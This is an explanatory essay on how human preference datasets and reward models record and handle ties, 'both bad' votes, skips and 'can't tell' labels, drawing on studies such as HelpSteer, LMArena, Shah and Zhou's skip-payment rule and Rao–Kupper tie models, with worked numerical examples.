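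Richard Carson and colleagues tested a "would not vote" option in *Referendum Design and Contingent Valuation* (1998), using a survey about a plan to protect Alaskan waters from another large oil spill. Some people could vote only for or against the plan, while others could also say they would not vote. When the researchers counted "would not vote" as a vote against, the results matched those from the group without the option. This suggests that most people who said they would not vote would otherwise have voted against the plan.

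That finding shows how the group would have answered if forced, but it doesn't explain why. It also depends on there being a proposal to reject. A person unsure about a new tax can vote to leave things as they are, but a comparison between two AI answers has no such default. "Cannot judge" can't mean "no" there, because rejecting one answer means choosing the other.

### Paying people to skip when unsure

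Follow-up questions rely on people giving honest reasons. Paying labellers differently can instead change their incentives. Labellers usually earn money for finished work or correct answers, so even someone with a 10% chance of being right does better by guessing than by leaving a blank.

In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) designed a payment rule that makes skipping worthwhile when a worker is unsure. The developer hides some test questions with known answers among the others and calculates a bonus from those alone. The bonus starts small, and each correct answer to a test question multiplies it by 1/*T*, where *T* is the level of confidence the developer wants. A skip leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero.

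In their example, *T* is one half and there are three test questions. The bonus starts at 10 cents and doubles with each correct answer, up to 80 cents. A worker who gets two answers right and skips the third gets 40 cents, but would get nothing for answering the third one wrong.

To see where the threshold comes from, take a worker who believes an answer is right with probability *p*. Answering multiplies the expected bonus by

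*p* × (1/*T*) + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*/*T*

and skipping multiplies it by 1. Answering is therefore better when *p* is above *T*, and skipping is better when it is below. Workers don't know which questions are tests, so they have the same reason to follow this rule on all of them.

The table shows *p*/*T* for two thresholds on a question with two possible answers, such as which of two texts contains a factual error.

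| Confidence in the likelier answer | *T* = 1/2 (bonus doubles) | *T* = 2/3 (bonus grows by half) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 60% | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| 70% | 1.40 | 1.05 |
| 90% | 1.80 | 1.35 |

Doubling the payment for each correct answer gives nobody a reason to skip a question with two possible answers, because a person is always at least 50% confident in the likelier one. The confidence threshold for answering has to be higher, and Shah and Zhou set it at two thirds when they asked workers whether photographs showed the Golden Gate Bridge. Under that rule, Ines should skip if she is 60% sure, and a family doctor who is 80% sure should answer.

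A gentler rule would pay for each question separately, in full for a correct answer and in part for a skip. This additive rule can produce the same threshold but pays far more to people who do no work. With three test questions, a threshold of two thirds and a top bonus of 80 cents, someone who guesses at random on two-answer questions would expect 40 cents under the additive rule and 10 cents under Shah and Zhou's. Someone who skips everything would get about 53 cents under the additive rule and 24 cents under Shah and Zhou's.

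Those 24 cents can't be reduced to zero. Shah and Zhou proved that if people who skip everything get no bonus, no payment rule can give a worker who is unsure of every answer an incentive to skip them all, because a guess has some chance of paying. They also proved that theirs is the only rule with the right threshold that pays no bonus to a worker whose attempted test answers are all wrong.

They tested the rule in 2013 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The nine tasks included identifying dog breeds, reading number plates and transcribing speech. For each task, 35 workers had no skip option and earned a fixed sum for each correct test answer, 35 could skip under the new rule, and 35 could also state how confident they were. Workers completed 945 tasks in total.

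Workers who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they answered, and the total cost was similar or lower. Part of that improvement is automatic, because people left out questions they would have got wrong. To see whether the final data were better, Shah and Zhou took the five multiple-choice tasks, drew random groups of 3 to 11 workers and let the majority decide each answer. In most cases the groups that could skip still had a lower error rate, and in many cases it was at most half that of the groups that couldn't.

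The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the payment rule. The first group had neither the skip button nor the new bonus, so the button alone might have produced some of the gain. A fourth group with a skip button and ordinary pay would have separated the two effects. Shah and Zhou also call their results preliminary, since people who work under a rule for only a few minutes, for a few cents, may not figure out how best to respond to it.

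The third group's bonus can also sort answers by confidence. In the bridge task, when a worker marked the highest confidence level, a correct answer multiplied the bonus by 1.5 and a wrong answer reduced it to zero. At the middle level, a correct answer multiplied it by 1.4 and a wrong answer halved it. If *p* is the probability that the answer is correct, the middle level gives a higher expected bonus than skipping when 1.4*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) is above 1, or *p* is above about 56%. The highest level gives the highest expected bonus when *p* is above about 83%. Answers with higher stated confidence were correct more often.

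All of this depends on workers knowing how sure they are. Overconfident workers will answer too often, and workers who dislike risk will skip too often, although Shah and Zhou argue that good and bad luck average out for workers who do dozens of small tasks a day.

The rule is harder to apply to preference labels because it needs test questions with one correct answer. A developer could use pairs in which one answer contains a known dangerous error, but many pairs contain no such error. If the developer treated an expert's preference as the correct answer, labellers would earn most by predicting that preference instead of reporting their own.

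Even on good test pairs, the bonus distinguishes only some of the motives for skipping. It discourages Mei from skipping but not Ines, and Owen would also skip if he thinks each answer is equally likely to match the official one. Ruth, the nurse who finds both warfarin answers unsafe, may be quite sure that B is less dangerous. She would then earn more by choosing B than by skipping, and the data wouldn't show that she rejected both answers unless the screen also let her mark both as bad.

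## What preference datasets record when nobody wins

The designer of a labelling task decides which answers people can give when they don't pick a winner, such as "neither" or a skip. Whoever prepares the data then decides which of these answers to keep. The labelling instructions show what the designer intended each answer to mean, and comparing the instructions with the finished dataset shows how much of that meaning the dataset preserves.

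### "Tie" and "can't tell"

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) tested the method that much of today's reward-model training builds on, using simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the clip in which better things happened. They could also press separate keys for "tie" and "can't tell".

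The researchers stored each tie as a label with equal weight on the two clips and left "can't tell" answers out of their database. The article describes the omitted pairs as ones the person found incomparable, but the instructions told contractors to press "can't tell" if they didn't understand what was going on or found the clip hard to evaluate. The same answer could therefore mean confusion, ignorance or incomparability.

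A tie, recorded as a half-and-half label, could also stand for either two failures or two successes. In one task the robot had to keep a pendulum upright, and the instructions warned contractors to expect many ties in which the pendulum had fallen.

Christiano and colleagues also tried to prevent non-choices. Contractors had to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging it, which helped them understand what they were comparing. The instructions also asked them to avoid "can't tell" unless they were truly confused, and to prefer a visible, upright pendulum to one that was off the screen. The pendulum rule turns missing information into a preference, so a low rate of "can't tell" in that task doesn't mean that contractors could see both pendulums.

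### When labellers may not call a tie

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) describe a dataset from the chip company Nvidia in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. They removed the tie option to stop labellers from avoiding a choice and make them look harder for small differences. Labellers could pick a winner in six ways, from "slightly better" to "much better" on each side, or choose a seventh option, "neither response is valid".

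People still saw pairs they thought were equal, and under the guidelines they had to prefer the shorter answer. Some "slightly better" labels may therefore record only which answer was shorter.

Labellers had also scored each answer separately for helpfulness. In 45.5% of pairs with equal scores, they still consistently preferred one answer. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that comparisons capture differences that scores miss. That may be true, but labellers who found the answers equal and followed the length rule would also have agreed with each other.

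Ties came back into the data anyway, by arithmetic. Three to five people labelled each pair, on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) with no zero. The researchers averaged the three most similar labels and rounded to the nearest whole number. If two people thought the first answer slightly better and one thought the second slightly better, the result was

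(−1 − 1 + 1) / 3 = −0.33, which rounds to 0.

The final figure was zero in 22% of pairs. Labellers had no way to say that two answers were equally good, and two out of three may have preferred the same one, so a zero does not necessarily mean a tie. The researchers excluded these pairs from training because they had little confidence in the preference.

They also excluded "neither" labels, and some labellers had skipped tasks they felt unable to rate, so fewer than 10% of pairs had under three usable labels. If labellers used the skip option as intended, a skip means they couldn't judge the answers, whereas "neither" means they rejected both. The guidelines illustrate "neither" with a question about the time in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. One answer is 8 pm and the other 10 pm, but the correct time is 4 am or 5 am the next day, depending on the season.

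After all the filtering, agreement between labellers rose from 0.49 to 0.88 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect. Much of that rise was automatic, because the researchers had removed the pairs on which people disagreed.

### One "neither" removes the pair

The successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), has more than 40,000 pairs and drew on over 6,400 labellers. Wang, Zeng and colleagues removed a pair if even one of its three to five labellers chose "neither response is valid". They say the earlier dataset followed the same rule, but the earlier article seems to describe dropping only the individual labels.

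The rule magnifies rare responses. Suppose each labeller independently has a 5% chance of choosing "neither" on any pair. The chance that a pair disappears is then

1 − 0.95³ = 14% with three labellers, and 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% with five.

If an emergency nurse rejects both answers and four colleagues prefer B, the pair is dropped, and the final data contain neither her warning nor their preference. A labeller who misreads the button and rejects both answers by mistake has the same effect. Pairs with more labellers are also more likely to be dropped, even if the answers are no worse, because any one labeller can remove a pair.

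The guidelines do make Karl's mistake easier to catch. They reserve "neither" for pairs so bad that there is no point in naming a winner, and require both answers to have a helpfulness score of 1 or 2 out of 5. Karl pressed "neither" to report that he had found no errors, so he presumably would have given both answers high scores. A developer could easily search for "neither" responses with high scores and ask him again.

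Labellers also check each task against a list of flags before rating anything, and they don't rate a task if any flag applies. Some flags mark tasks that need knowledge the labeller may not have, such as programming or fluency in another language. Others cover private information, questions about recent events, requests no model could fulfil, and requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice.

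The warfarin question would get that last flag. Ruth and the other five labellers would never reach the "neither" button. Anyone using the dataset to estimate how often people reject both answers would therefore miss the subjects where a bad answer can do the most harm.

### What other protocols offer

Scale AI, a data-labelling company, runs a public ranking of chatbots in which users sometimes compare two answers during a conversation. According to its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), users can skip a comparison, but only before they see the answers. They probably skip because they are busy, don't want to do the extra work or object to the comparison itself. They can't be rejecting the answers or judging them equal, because they haven't seen them yet. Users who continue can choose "both good" or "both bad", but the ranking appears to treat both choices as the same tie because it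 has only three values (0, 0.5 and 1).

*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* used a single label for "both bad" and "cannot judge" in its audit, and also gave each answer half a win in such cases. It reports the label for 8.3% of 1,500 pairs. Labellers could see the correct answer, so they probably didn't use the label because they were unable to judge. The label never appeared in the 500 comparisons that covered several responses at once, but made up 11% to 14% of the others. That would fit labellers rejecting both answers, since a system is less likely to fail on a whole set of questions than on one, but the records can't confirm it.

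Other teams discard pairs that labellers can't decide. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) dropped a pair if the labeller could not determine which answer was better. In its example, both answers to a vague question ask the user to clarify, in slightly different words. Those answers are about equally good, and the labeller's indecision probably reflects that rather than ignorance or confusion. Dropping the pair discards this judgement. Later in the project, the team concluded that describing the differences between two answers might be more valuable.

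A person may also decline to choose because the prompt makes no sense. The protocol for Aya, a multilingual language model released in 2024, separates that case from "both good" and "both bad". *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI agents handle personal information, has a button marked "Unsure/Flag for Review" beside its five-point scale. By contrast, the five options in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* include "about the same" but nothing for two bad answers, so people who disliked both had to pick a winner or call them equal.

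| Protocol | Non-choices on offer | What the developers did with them |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Tie; can't tell | Stored ties as half-and-half labels; dropped "can't tell" |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Neither valid; skip if unable to rate | Excluded both |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Flags for unsuitable tasks; neither valid | Left flagged tasks unrated; removed a pair after one "neither" |
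| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Cannot determine a preference | Discarded the pair |
| Scale AI | Skip before seeing the answers; both good; both bad | Coded every rating as 0, 0.5 or 1 |
| Learning When to Trust | Tie; both bad / cannot judge | Gave each side half a win |
| Memory-Aware Reward Modeling | About the same | Tested models only on "much better" judgements |
| PrivacyAlign | Unsure / flag for review | Marked the pair for review |

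### One set of votes, four ways to count them

People who use a dataset may combine different kinds of non-choice even when the dataset records them separately. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public website where visitors write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote. In a release of about 140,000 conversations, LMArena (2025) recorded the result of each vote as a win for one model, a tie or "both bad".

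Researchers have since counted these votes in different ways. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a version of that release, scores a win as 1, a tie as 0.5, and a loss or "both bad" as 0. In other work on Arena votes, *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) leaves out "both bad" and counts a tie as half a win for each model. The main experiments in *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) leave out both ties and "both bad" votes, while a further comparison counts either one as half a win for each model.

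To see how much this matters, take 100 invented votes on models A and B. A wins 40, B wins 25, 15 are ties and 20 are "both bad". As simple win rates, the four methods give:

| Treatment | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| Drop ties and "both bad" | 40/65 = 62% | 25/65 = 38% |
| Drop "both bad", split ties | 47.5/80 = 59% | 32.5/80 = 41% |
| Split ties and "both bad" | 57.5/100 = 57.5% | 42.5/100 = 42.5% |
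| Split ties, score "both bad" as a loss for each | 47.5/100 = 47.5% | 32.5/100 = 32.5% |

Model A leads in every row. In the first three rows, the scores add up to 100%, so they can't show whether people disliked both models. In the last row, they add up to 80%, and the missing 20 points are votes that rejected both. That method keeps some information about absolute quality, but a single zero doesn't show whether the model lost to a good answer or the voter rejected both.

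After a vote, LMArena lets people continue the conversation with two new models. Normally both models receive the winning answer as part of the conversation, but after a tie or a "both bad" vote, each receives the previous answer from its own side. Someone who has just rejected two answers then judges replies that build on them, and may press "both bad" again because of the earlier answers. About 30% of votes come after the first in a conversation, so treating every vote as a fresh judgement could be misleading.

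### Do draws mean the models are equal?

Ranking systems borrowed from chess take a draw as evidence that two players are close in strength. In the Elo system, a player rated 100 points above the opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−100/400)) = 0.64

A draw counts as a score of 0.5, so a stronger player with an expected score of 0.64 loses rating points. If the system changes ratings by 10 times the difference between actual and expected scores, the stronger player loses 1.4 points and the weaker one gains 1.4.

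Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested whether this makes sense for language models. They used three sets of Arena votes, covering about 106,000 comparisons of text models, 24,000 of search systems and 30,000 of models that can interpret images. Draws made up roughly 30% to 40% of each set. They went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. They did this once in the usual way and once without updating after draws.

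Ignoring draws slightly improved predictions, even though the system still had to predict draws in the test. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.5% to 3% in relative terms, depending on the rating system. For Elo on the search data, for example, it rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Leaving out the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gain didn't come from using less data.

The researchers then asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to rate 3,000 queries from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest queries as on the others, and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. Models with similar skill ratings hardly drew more often than models with different ones. Tang and colleagues concluded that a draw mostly reflects the query. For example, two models of different general ability will both correctly name the capital of France.

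This explanation fits ties but not "both bad", because people presumably reject both answers more often when a question is hard. The conclusion therefore depends on what the researchers counted as a draw.

### Ties and rejections in one category

The article has only three outcomes (win, loss and draw) and never mentions a "both bad" button. Its draws very likely include both ties and "both bad" votes, judging by figures from other papers. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed a log of 1.8 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024, of which 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both bad". Neither figure is near 30%, but they add up to 35.7%. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* reports a similar split for part of the search data, with about 19% ties and 11% "both bad".

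If the draws are pooled, the published ratio of 1.37 could hide two opposite patterns. In this invented example, ties are much more common on easy queries and rejections are much rarer:

| Outcome | Easiest queries | Other queries | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | 42% | 17% | 2.5 |
| Both bad | 6% | 18% | 0.33 |
| Either | 48% | 35% | 1.37 |

The link between ties and easy queries may thus be stronger than the article reports. Pooling could also explain why the researchers found no clear change in draws at the other difficulty levels, because ties could fall as queries get harder while rejections rise by about the same amount.

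The accuracy result is ambiguous for the same reason. People who reject both answers may still think one is worse, as Ruth does. If the rating system moves the two models' ratings closer together after every such vote, it adds an error that ignoring those votes would remove. The whole improvement might come from ignoring rejections, and ordinary ties might still carry useful information about the models. Finding out would require running the test twice, once leaving out only ties and once leaving out only rejections.

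Tang and colleagues give good reason to doubt that a pooled draw shows equal ability. Their results don't show that ties are uninformative, and can't show why any particular voter declined to name a winner.

### Voters who became harder to please

Ties and rejections have also followed different trends over time. To find out whether people had become stricter about AI, Chen and colleagues looked at 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that never changed, such as dated versions from OpenAI and Anthropic. For the same pair of models, the share of "both bad" votes rose by an average of 1.7 percentage points a month, while the share of ties stayed about the same. "Both bad" votes became more common in all 14 pairs with enough votes both early and late, rising from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

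Their explanation uses a minimum standard, like the threshold in Gerasimou's model of rejection, except that this standard can rise over time. If A is worth 6 and B is worth 5, a voter with a standard of 5.5 chooses A. If the standard rises to 6.5, the same voter rejects both, although A is still better.

The votes fit this account fairly well. The extra rejections came from votes that would earlier have named a winner. Among votes that did name one, the stronger model won as often at the end of 2024 as at the start. If voters had simply become careless, its share of wins should have moved closer to half. The flat rate of ties is harder to explain, because a higher standard should also turn some ties between mediocre answers into rejections. However, the estimate is imprecise enough to allow a small fall in ties.

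The main alternative explanation is that the questions got harder. The log doesn't include the text of the prompts, but it records their language, length and tags for several kinds of difficulty. Controlling for these reduced the monthly rise only slightly, to about 1.6 points. The rise also appeared among voters followed for at least a month, so it wasn't only due to a change in who was voting. However, the researchers identified voters by a code based on their network address, so one "voter" may be several people in the same office or household.

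If people reject both answers more often each month, an analyst who pools those rejections with ties would see the share of draws between two unchanged models rise, and might conclude that the models had become more alike.

### Why labellers disagree with each other

A pair of answers can also lack a winner when every labeller has picked one, because the labellers disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied such disagreement in two datasets with several labels for each pair. In MultiPref, four labellers compared each pair and could call a tie. In HelpSteer2, labellers gave each answer a separate helpfulness score. The paper counted a pair as diverging if labellers favoured different answers, unless every labeller either had only a slight preference or called a tie. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

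They read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. A pair could have more than one, so the columns total more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt can mean different things | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, as in poems and stories | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
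| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the model lacks the ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The first answer discusses what to consider in 356 words, and the second says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Someone who wants advice may prefer the first and someone in a hurry the second, and neither has made a mistake. Zhang and colleagues concluded that most disagreement comes from differences like this, not from labellers' errors.

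The finding matters for non-choices because one person can have the same conflicts, as Owen does. If two other pharmacists confidently chose different warfarin answers, their choices would average to zero, which would look like his indecision.

But the study doesn't show that labellers decline to choose for these reasons. It looked at people who disagreed, and some motives for declining, such as tiredness or objecting to the job, can't be identified from the text of two answers. The causes are also the researchers' own interpretations. A labeller who preferred the short necklace answer might have liked its brevity, or might not have read the long one. When three of the researchers independently classified another 50 pairs from each dataset, they agreed only moderately, with scores of 0.59 and 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

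### Did anyone ask?

None of these protocols offers a list of possible reasons for declining, such as not knowing the subject, finding both answers unacceptable or objecting to the task, but several collect some explanation.

HelpSteer3-Preference has flags for why a labeller didn't rate a task, but every flag describes the task, so a labeller can't use them to report being tired or opposed to the project. Labellers who choose "neither" must also write a short justification that begins "@Response 1 is as unhelpful as @Response 2". Ruth would have to say that the two answers are equally bad, which she doesn't believe. The researchers then remove the pair from the preference data.

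In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, labellers rated their confidence from 1 to 3 and could add a note on ambiguous or malformed cases. A low score beside "both bad / cannot judge" would suggest that the labeller could not judge. The researchers used the notes only for quality control.

*PrivacyAlign* has the fullest record. Its labellers tick boxes to show whether each answer leaks sensitive information or misses relevant information, and write an explanation before saving their work. They do this before seeing an AI-written comparison of the answers, so the comparison can't supply their reasons. If a labeller ticks "leaks" for both answers and then presses "Unsure", they probably meant to reject both. If the boxes are empty, the labeller may lack knowledge or find the answers equal, and the explanation might show which. A language model also checked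 whether each explanation supported the button the labeller had pressed.

Written justifications can record ties that a form doesn't let labellers select. HelpSteer2-Preference required labellers to justify their choices, and 7.6% of the justifications didn't state which answer was better. Some of these said the two answers were equal, although the form had no such option. The researchers wanted every justification in the same format, so they left out those that didn't state which answer was better.

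## What a reward model learns from each treatment of non-choices

Before training a reward model, a developer has to decide what each non-choice should do to the scores. There are four main treatments:

- drop the response, so that it has no effect on training
- score it as a tie, with half a win for each answer
- model ties explicitly, with a formula that predicts ties as well as wins
- model an outside option, so that "neither" counts as a choice that beat both answers

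The best treatment depends on why the person didn't choose. A tie model fits Owen's non-choice if he found the two warfarin answers equal, while an outside option fits Ruth's because she found both unsafe. If the developer guesses the reason wrong, the reward model's scores will misrepresent the answers.

### Dropping the response

The standard Bradley–Terry model has no third outcome, so dropping non-choices is the simplest treatment. It also removes any record of how bad both answers were. Suppose the scores of two answers to the same prompt both change by an amount c. The probability that A wins is then

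exp(r_A + c) / (exp(r_A + c) + exp(r_B + c)) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

because exp(c) multiplies every term and cancels out. If a developer tried to record "both bad" by lowering both scores equally, none of the model's predictions would change. One network scores the answers to every prompt, so bad answers may still tend to get low scores, but no comparison in the training data tests whether they do.

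*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of dropping rejections, using simulated robots. A program that knew the true reward for each movement stood in for a human teacher and compared pairs of short clips. One version skipped a pair if each clip's total reward fell below a threshold, meaning that neither showed the wanted behaviour. The researchers discarded those pairs. Another version called two clips equal if their rewards were close, and the researchers stored that answer as half a win for each.

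Neither change did much harm. On a difficult task with a four-legged robot, both teachers produced better results than one that always named the correct clip. Wrong answers did more harm, and robots often learned poorly from a teacher that named the wrong clip 10% of the time.

This result may not carry over to chatbots. All the clips show the same robot task, so a clip of a robot lying on its back can still get a low score by losing to clips of it walking. Labellers normally compare a chatbot's answer only with other answers to the same prompt. If every answer to the warfarin question is unsafe, no comparison shows how far they fall short of a good one. The simulated teachers also never skipped out of ignorance. The program could determine exactly which clip was better, even when Lee and colleagues describe the skipped clips as incomparable.

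### Half a win each, or a formula for ties

The statisticians Rao and Kupper proposed a formula for ties in 1967. They reasoned that judges cannot notice very small differences, so a judge will declare a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold. Their formula has one extra number, θ, which is at least 1 and sets the size of the threshold:

P(A wins) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + θ exp(r_B))

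P(tie) = (θ² − 1) exp(r_A) exp(r_B) / [(exp(r_A) + θ exp(r_B)) × (exp(r_B) + θ exp(r_A))]

If θ is 1, there are no ties and the formula becomes Bradley–Terry. If θ is 3, two equally good answers tie half the time. At that θ, when A's score is one point above B's, A wins about 48% of the time, B wins 11%, and they tie 42%.

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out what happens if labellers see ties but the developer makes them pick a winner. They assumed that people would pick at random. Half of the ties then go to each answer, which on average has the same effect as scoring a tie as half a win. A's share in the example becomes

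0.475 + 0.415 / 2 = 0.683

and Bradley–Terry attributes this to a gap of ln(0.683 / 0.317) = 0.77 instead of 1. The better answer still has the higher score, but the difference is too small. That matters later, when the developer trains the AI system to score well but also penalises it for moving too far from its starting point. If the scores understate an improvement, the penalty counts for more.

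Liu and colleagues tested two remedies using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains an AI system on comparisons without a separate reward model. One remedy corrects the size of the gap in data that contain no ties. On a public dataset of human preferences from Anthropic, a small model trained with the correction identified the preferred answer 60% of the time, compared with 53% without it. Two AI judges also compared a larger model trained with the correction to an uncorrected model. They preferred the corrected model's answers in 56% and 54% of the cases where they named a winner.

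The other remedy is to train on the ties. The researchers had no human ties, so they used two language models to label pairs whose answers were equally good. One labeling produced 847 ties among more than 160,000 pairs, and the other produced 3,553. Both rates are far below the roughly 19% of Arena votes that were ties. The researchers therefore built training sets with higher shares of ties, and the tie formula's advantage over Bradley–Terry grew as that share rose. They name as their main limitation that it is unknown whether human ties would have the same effect.

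Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, also created ties automatically. For each sentence, they generated 32 translations and scored their quality with a program. The two with the closest scores became a tied pair, and the best and worst became a clear preference. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better translation as the winner, made the trained system worse. The same happened with summaries. Adding tied pairs did not cause this harm when training used the Rao–Kupper formula or a similar one by Davidson. This shows that developers can keep ties safely, but not that keeping them improves answers.

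Human ties are easier to find in chatbot rankings, where a single θ fits them badly. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.37 million Arena votes on 129 chatbots. Ties made up 20.4% of the votes, close to the rate of plain ties in other Arena data, so the analysis probably left out "both bad" votes. The original Rao–Kupper and Davidson formulas gave errors of more than 10% on ties. The paper's *factored tie model* gives each pair of chatbots its own threshold, the sum of a contribution from each chatbot. This reduced the error on ties about a hundredfold and improved the fit to wins and losses.

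Some of that improvement comes from having more parameters to adjust. The version Ameli and colleagues feature has 20 tie parameters for each chatbot, or 2,580 in total, to describe ties between 3,455 pairs. A threshold for a pair of chatbots is also hard to use in a reward model, which scores individual answers.

A threshold for each question might work better, since Tang and colleagues found that draws depended more on the question than on how close the two chatbots' ratings were. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) seems to contradict this, reporting that pairs of chatbots with narrower winning margins had more ties (a correlation of −0.575). Both findings could be right, because averaging hundreds of votes on each pair evens out differences between questions. Those differences remain in the individual judgements that a reward model has to predict.

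Tang and colleagues also provide some indirect evidence about explicit tie models. Of their four rating systems, TrueSkill has a built-in threshold for draws, and its predictions improved the least when the researchers ignored draws (0.5% on average, against 3.0% for Elo). This may be because TrueSkill was already making better use of draws, but Glicko-2, which has no such threshold, improved by only 0.7%.

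These tie formulas still can't record "both bad", because they also depend only on the gap between the two scores.

### Giving "neither" its own score

A model with an outside option gives choosing nothing its own score, t. The probability that a labeller rejects both answers is

P(neither) = exp(t) / (exp(t) + exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

The probability of choosing A is the same fraction with exp(r_A) on top. Only the differences between the scores and t matter, so the developer can set t to zero. The formula then predicts that a labeller who sees one answer alone is more likely to accept it than reject it if its score is above zero.

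In an invented sound pair, the answers score 1 and 0, so one is good and the other is borderline. In an invented unsafe pair, the answers score −2 and −3.

| Response | Sound pair (1, 0) | Unsafe pair (−2, −3) |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | 58% | 11% |
| B is better | 21% | 4% |
| Neither | 21% | 84% |
| A's share after dropping "neither" | 73% | 73% |

Labellers reject the unsafe pair four times as often as the other pair. Once the developer drops those rejections, A wins 73% of the remaining comparisons in each pair, so the two pairs look identical in the data that is left.

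Rho and Lee (2025) used this formula to train a reward model in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*. They let the standard for an acceptable answer vary with the prompt, because people may demand more from a factual answer than from a story. An answer's score is how far it is above or below that standard. The developer can estimate the score by dividing how often labellers choose the answer by how often they choose "neither", then taking the natural log. For A in the sound pair, this gives ln(0.576 / 0.212) = 1.

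Rho and Lee warn developers not to balance the data by removing some "neither" responses. Deleting half of them at random would raise every score by ln 2, or about 0.69, and make some unacceptable answers appear acceptable.

In their experiment, a small language model wrote two continuations for the opening of each film review, and a program scored them from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). To simulate a labeller, the researchers gave "neither" a score of zero, added random noise to each of the three scores, and recorded the option with the highest result. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these choices.

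They then used the reward model to pick the best of several continuations. With one candidate per prompt, it accepted 104 bad continuations. With 32 candidates it accepted 210, because each extra candidate was another chance to overrate a bad one. Generating the candidates in two batches of 16 and raising the standard for acceptance reduced the number to 63. Average quality fell slightly, from 0.486 to 0.466. A stricter standard will also reject more continuations that are good enough.

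A score with a meaningful zero is therefore useful, at least in this simple setting. But the experiment doesn't show that human "neither" responses can provide one. The simulated labellers followed the formula that the reward model assumed, and they never skipped out of tiredness or unfamiliarity with the subject. They were also very noisy. By the formula, they would reject both of two completely positive reviews 16% of the time, and accept one of two completely negative reviews 42% of the time.

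The formula also handles similar answers badly. If a labeller sees one answer with a score of 0, the formula predicts "neither" half the time. If the developer shows the same answer twice, the prediction falls to a third, although the labeller has no new reason to accept it. This follows from *Luce's choice axiom*, under which the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available.

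*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that the axiom fails for closely related chatbots in Arena votes. Based on the chatbots' overall scores, yi-large-preview had a 55% chance of beating yi-large, but it won 65% of their 229 decisive votes. Votes between two versions of the same chatbot also ended in ties more often (44%) than votes between unrelated chatbots (35%). Labellers often compare two answers from the same AI system, and these answers may be just as similar. Rho and Lee consider the axiom an acceptable approximation for their purposes, but say closely related options would need a more complex model.

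The standard for an acceptable answer can also rise over time. Chen and colleagues found that unchanged chatbots came to receive more "both bad" votes, an increase equivalent to a rise of about 0.5 in t in the outside-option formula. A developer who kept t at zero would see every score fall by about 0.5 even though the answers were no worse.

The trend was similar across chatbots, so the researchers could estimate it from some pairs and subtract it from others. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 percentage points a month to 0.19. Developers could make the same correction if labellers kept judging some of the same pairs.

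### Adding skips from ignorance

Now suppose that 20% of labellers skip the sound pair because, like Ines, they don't know the subject. The developer counts these skips as "neither", combining the two motives as the form in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* did. The other 80% of labellers respond as before:

- A is better: 0.8 × 0.576 = 0.461
- B is better: 0.8 × 0.212 = 0.170
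- neither or skip: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.212 = 0.370

The fitted score for A is now ln(0.461 / 0.370) = 0.22 instead of 1, and the score for B is ln(0.170 / 0.370) = −0.78 instead of 0. A good answer looks barely acceptable and a borderline one looks bad, although the labellers' opinions of them haven't changed. If more than about 27% of labellers skipped out of ignorance, A's score would also fall below zero.

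The table shows what a developer would infer from each treatment. Only the outside option gives the level of the rewards as well as the gap between them. The Rao–Kupper calculation uses the θ that best fits each column.

| Treatment | Sound pair | Unsafe pair | Sound pair with 20% ignorant skips |
|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | 1 and 0 | −2 and −3 | 1 and 0 |
| Drop | Gap of 1 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 1 |
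| Half a win each | Gap of 0.76 | Gap of 0.14 | Gap of 0.60 |
| Rao–Kupper | Gap of 0.81 | Gap of 0.54 | Gap of 0.72 |
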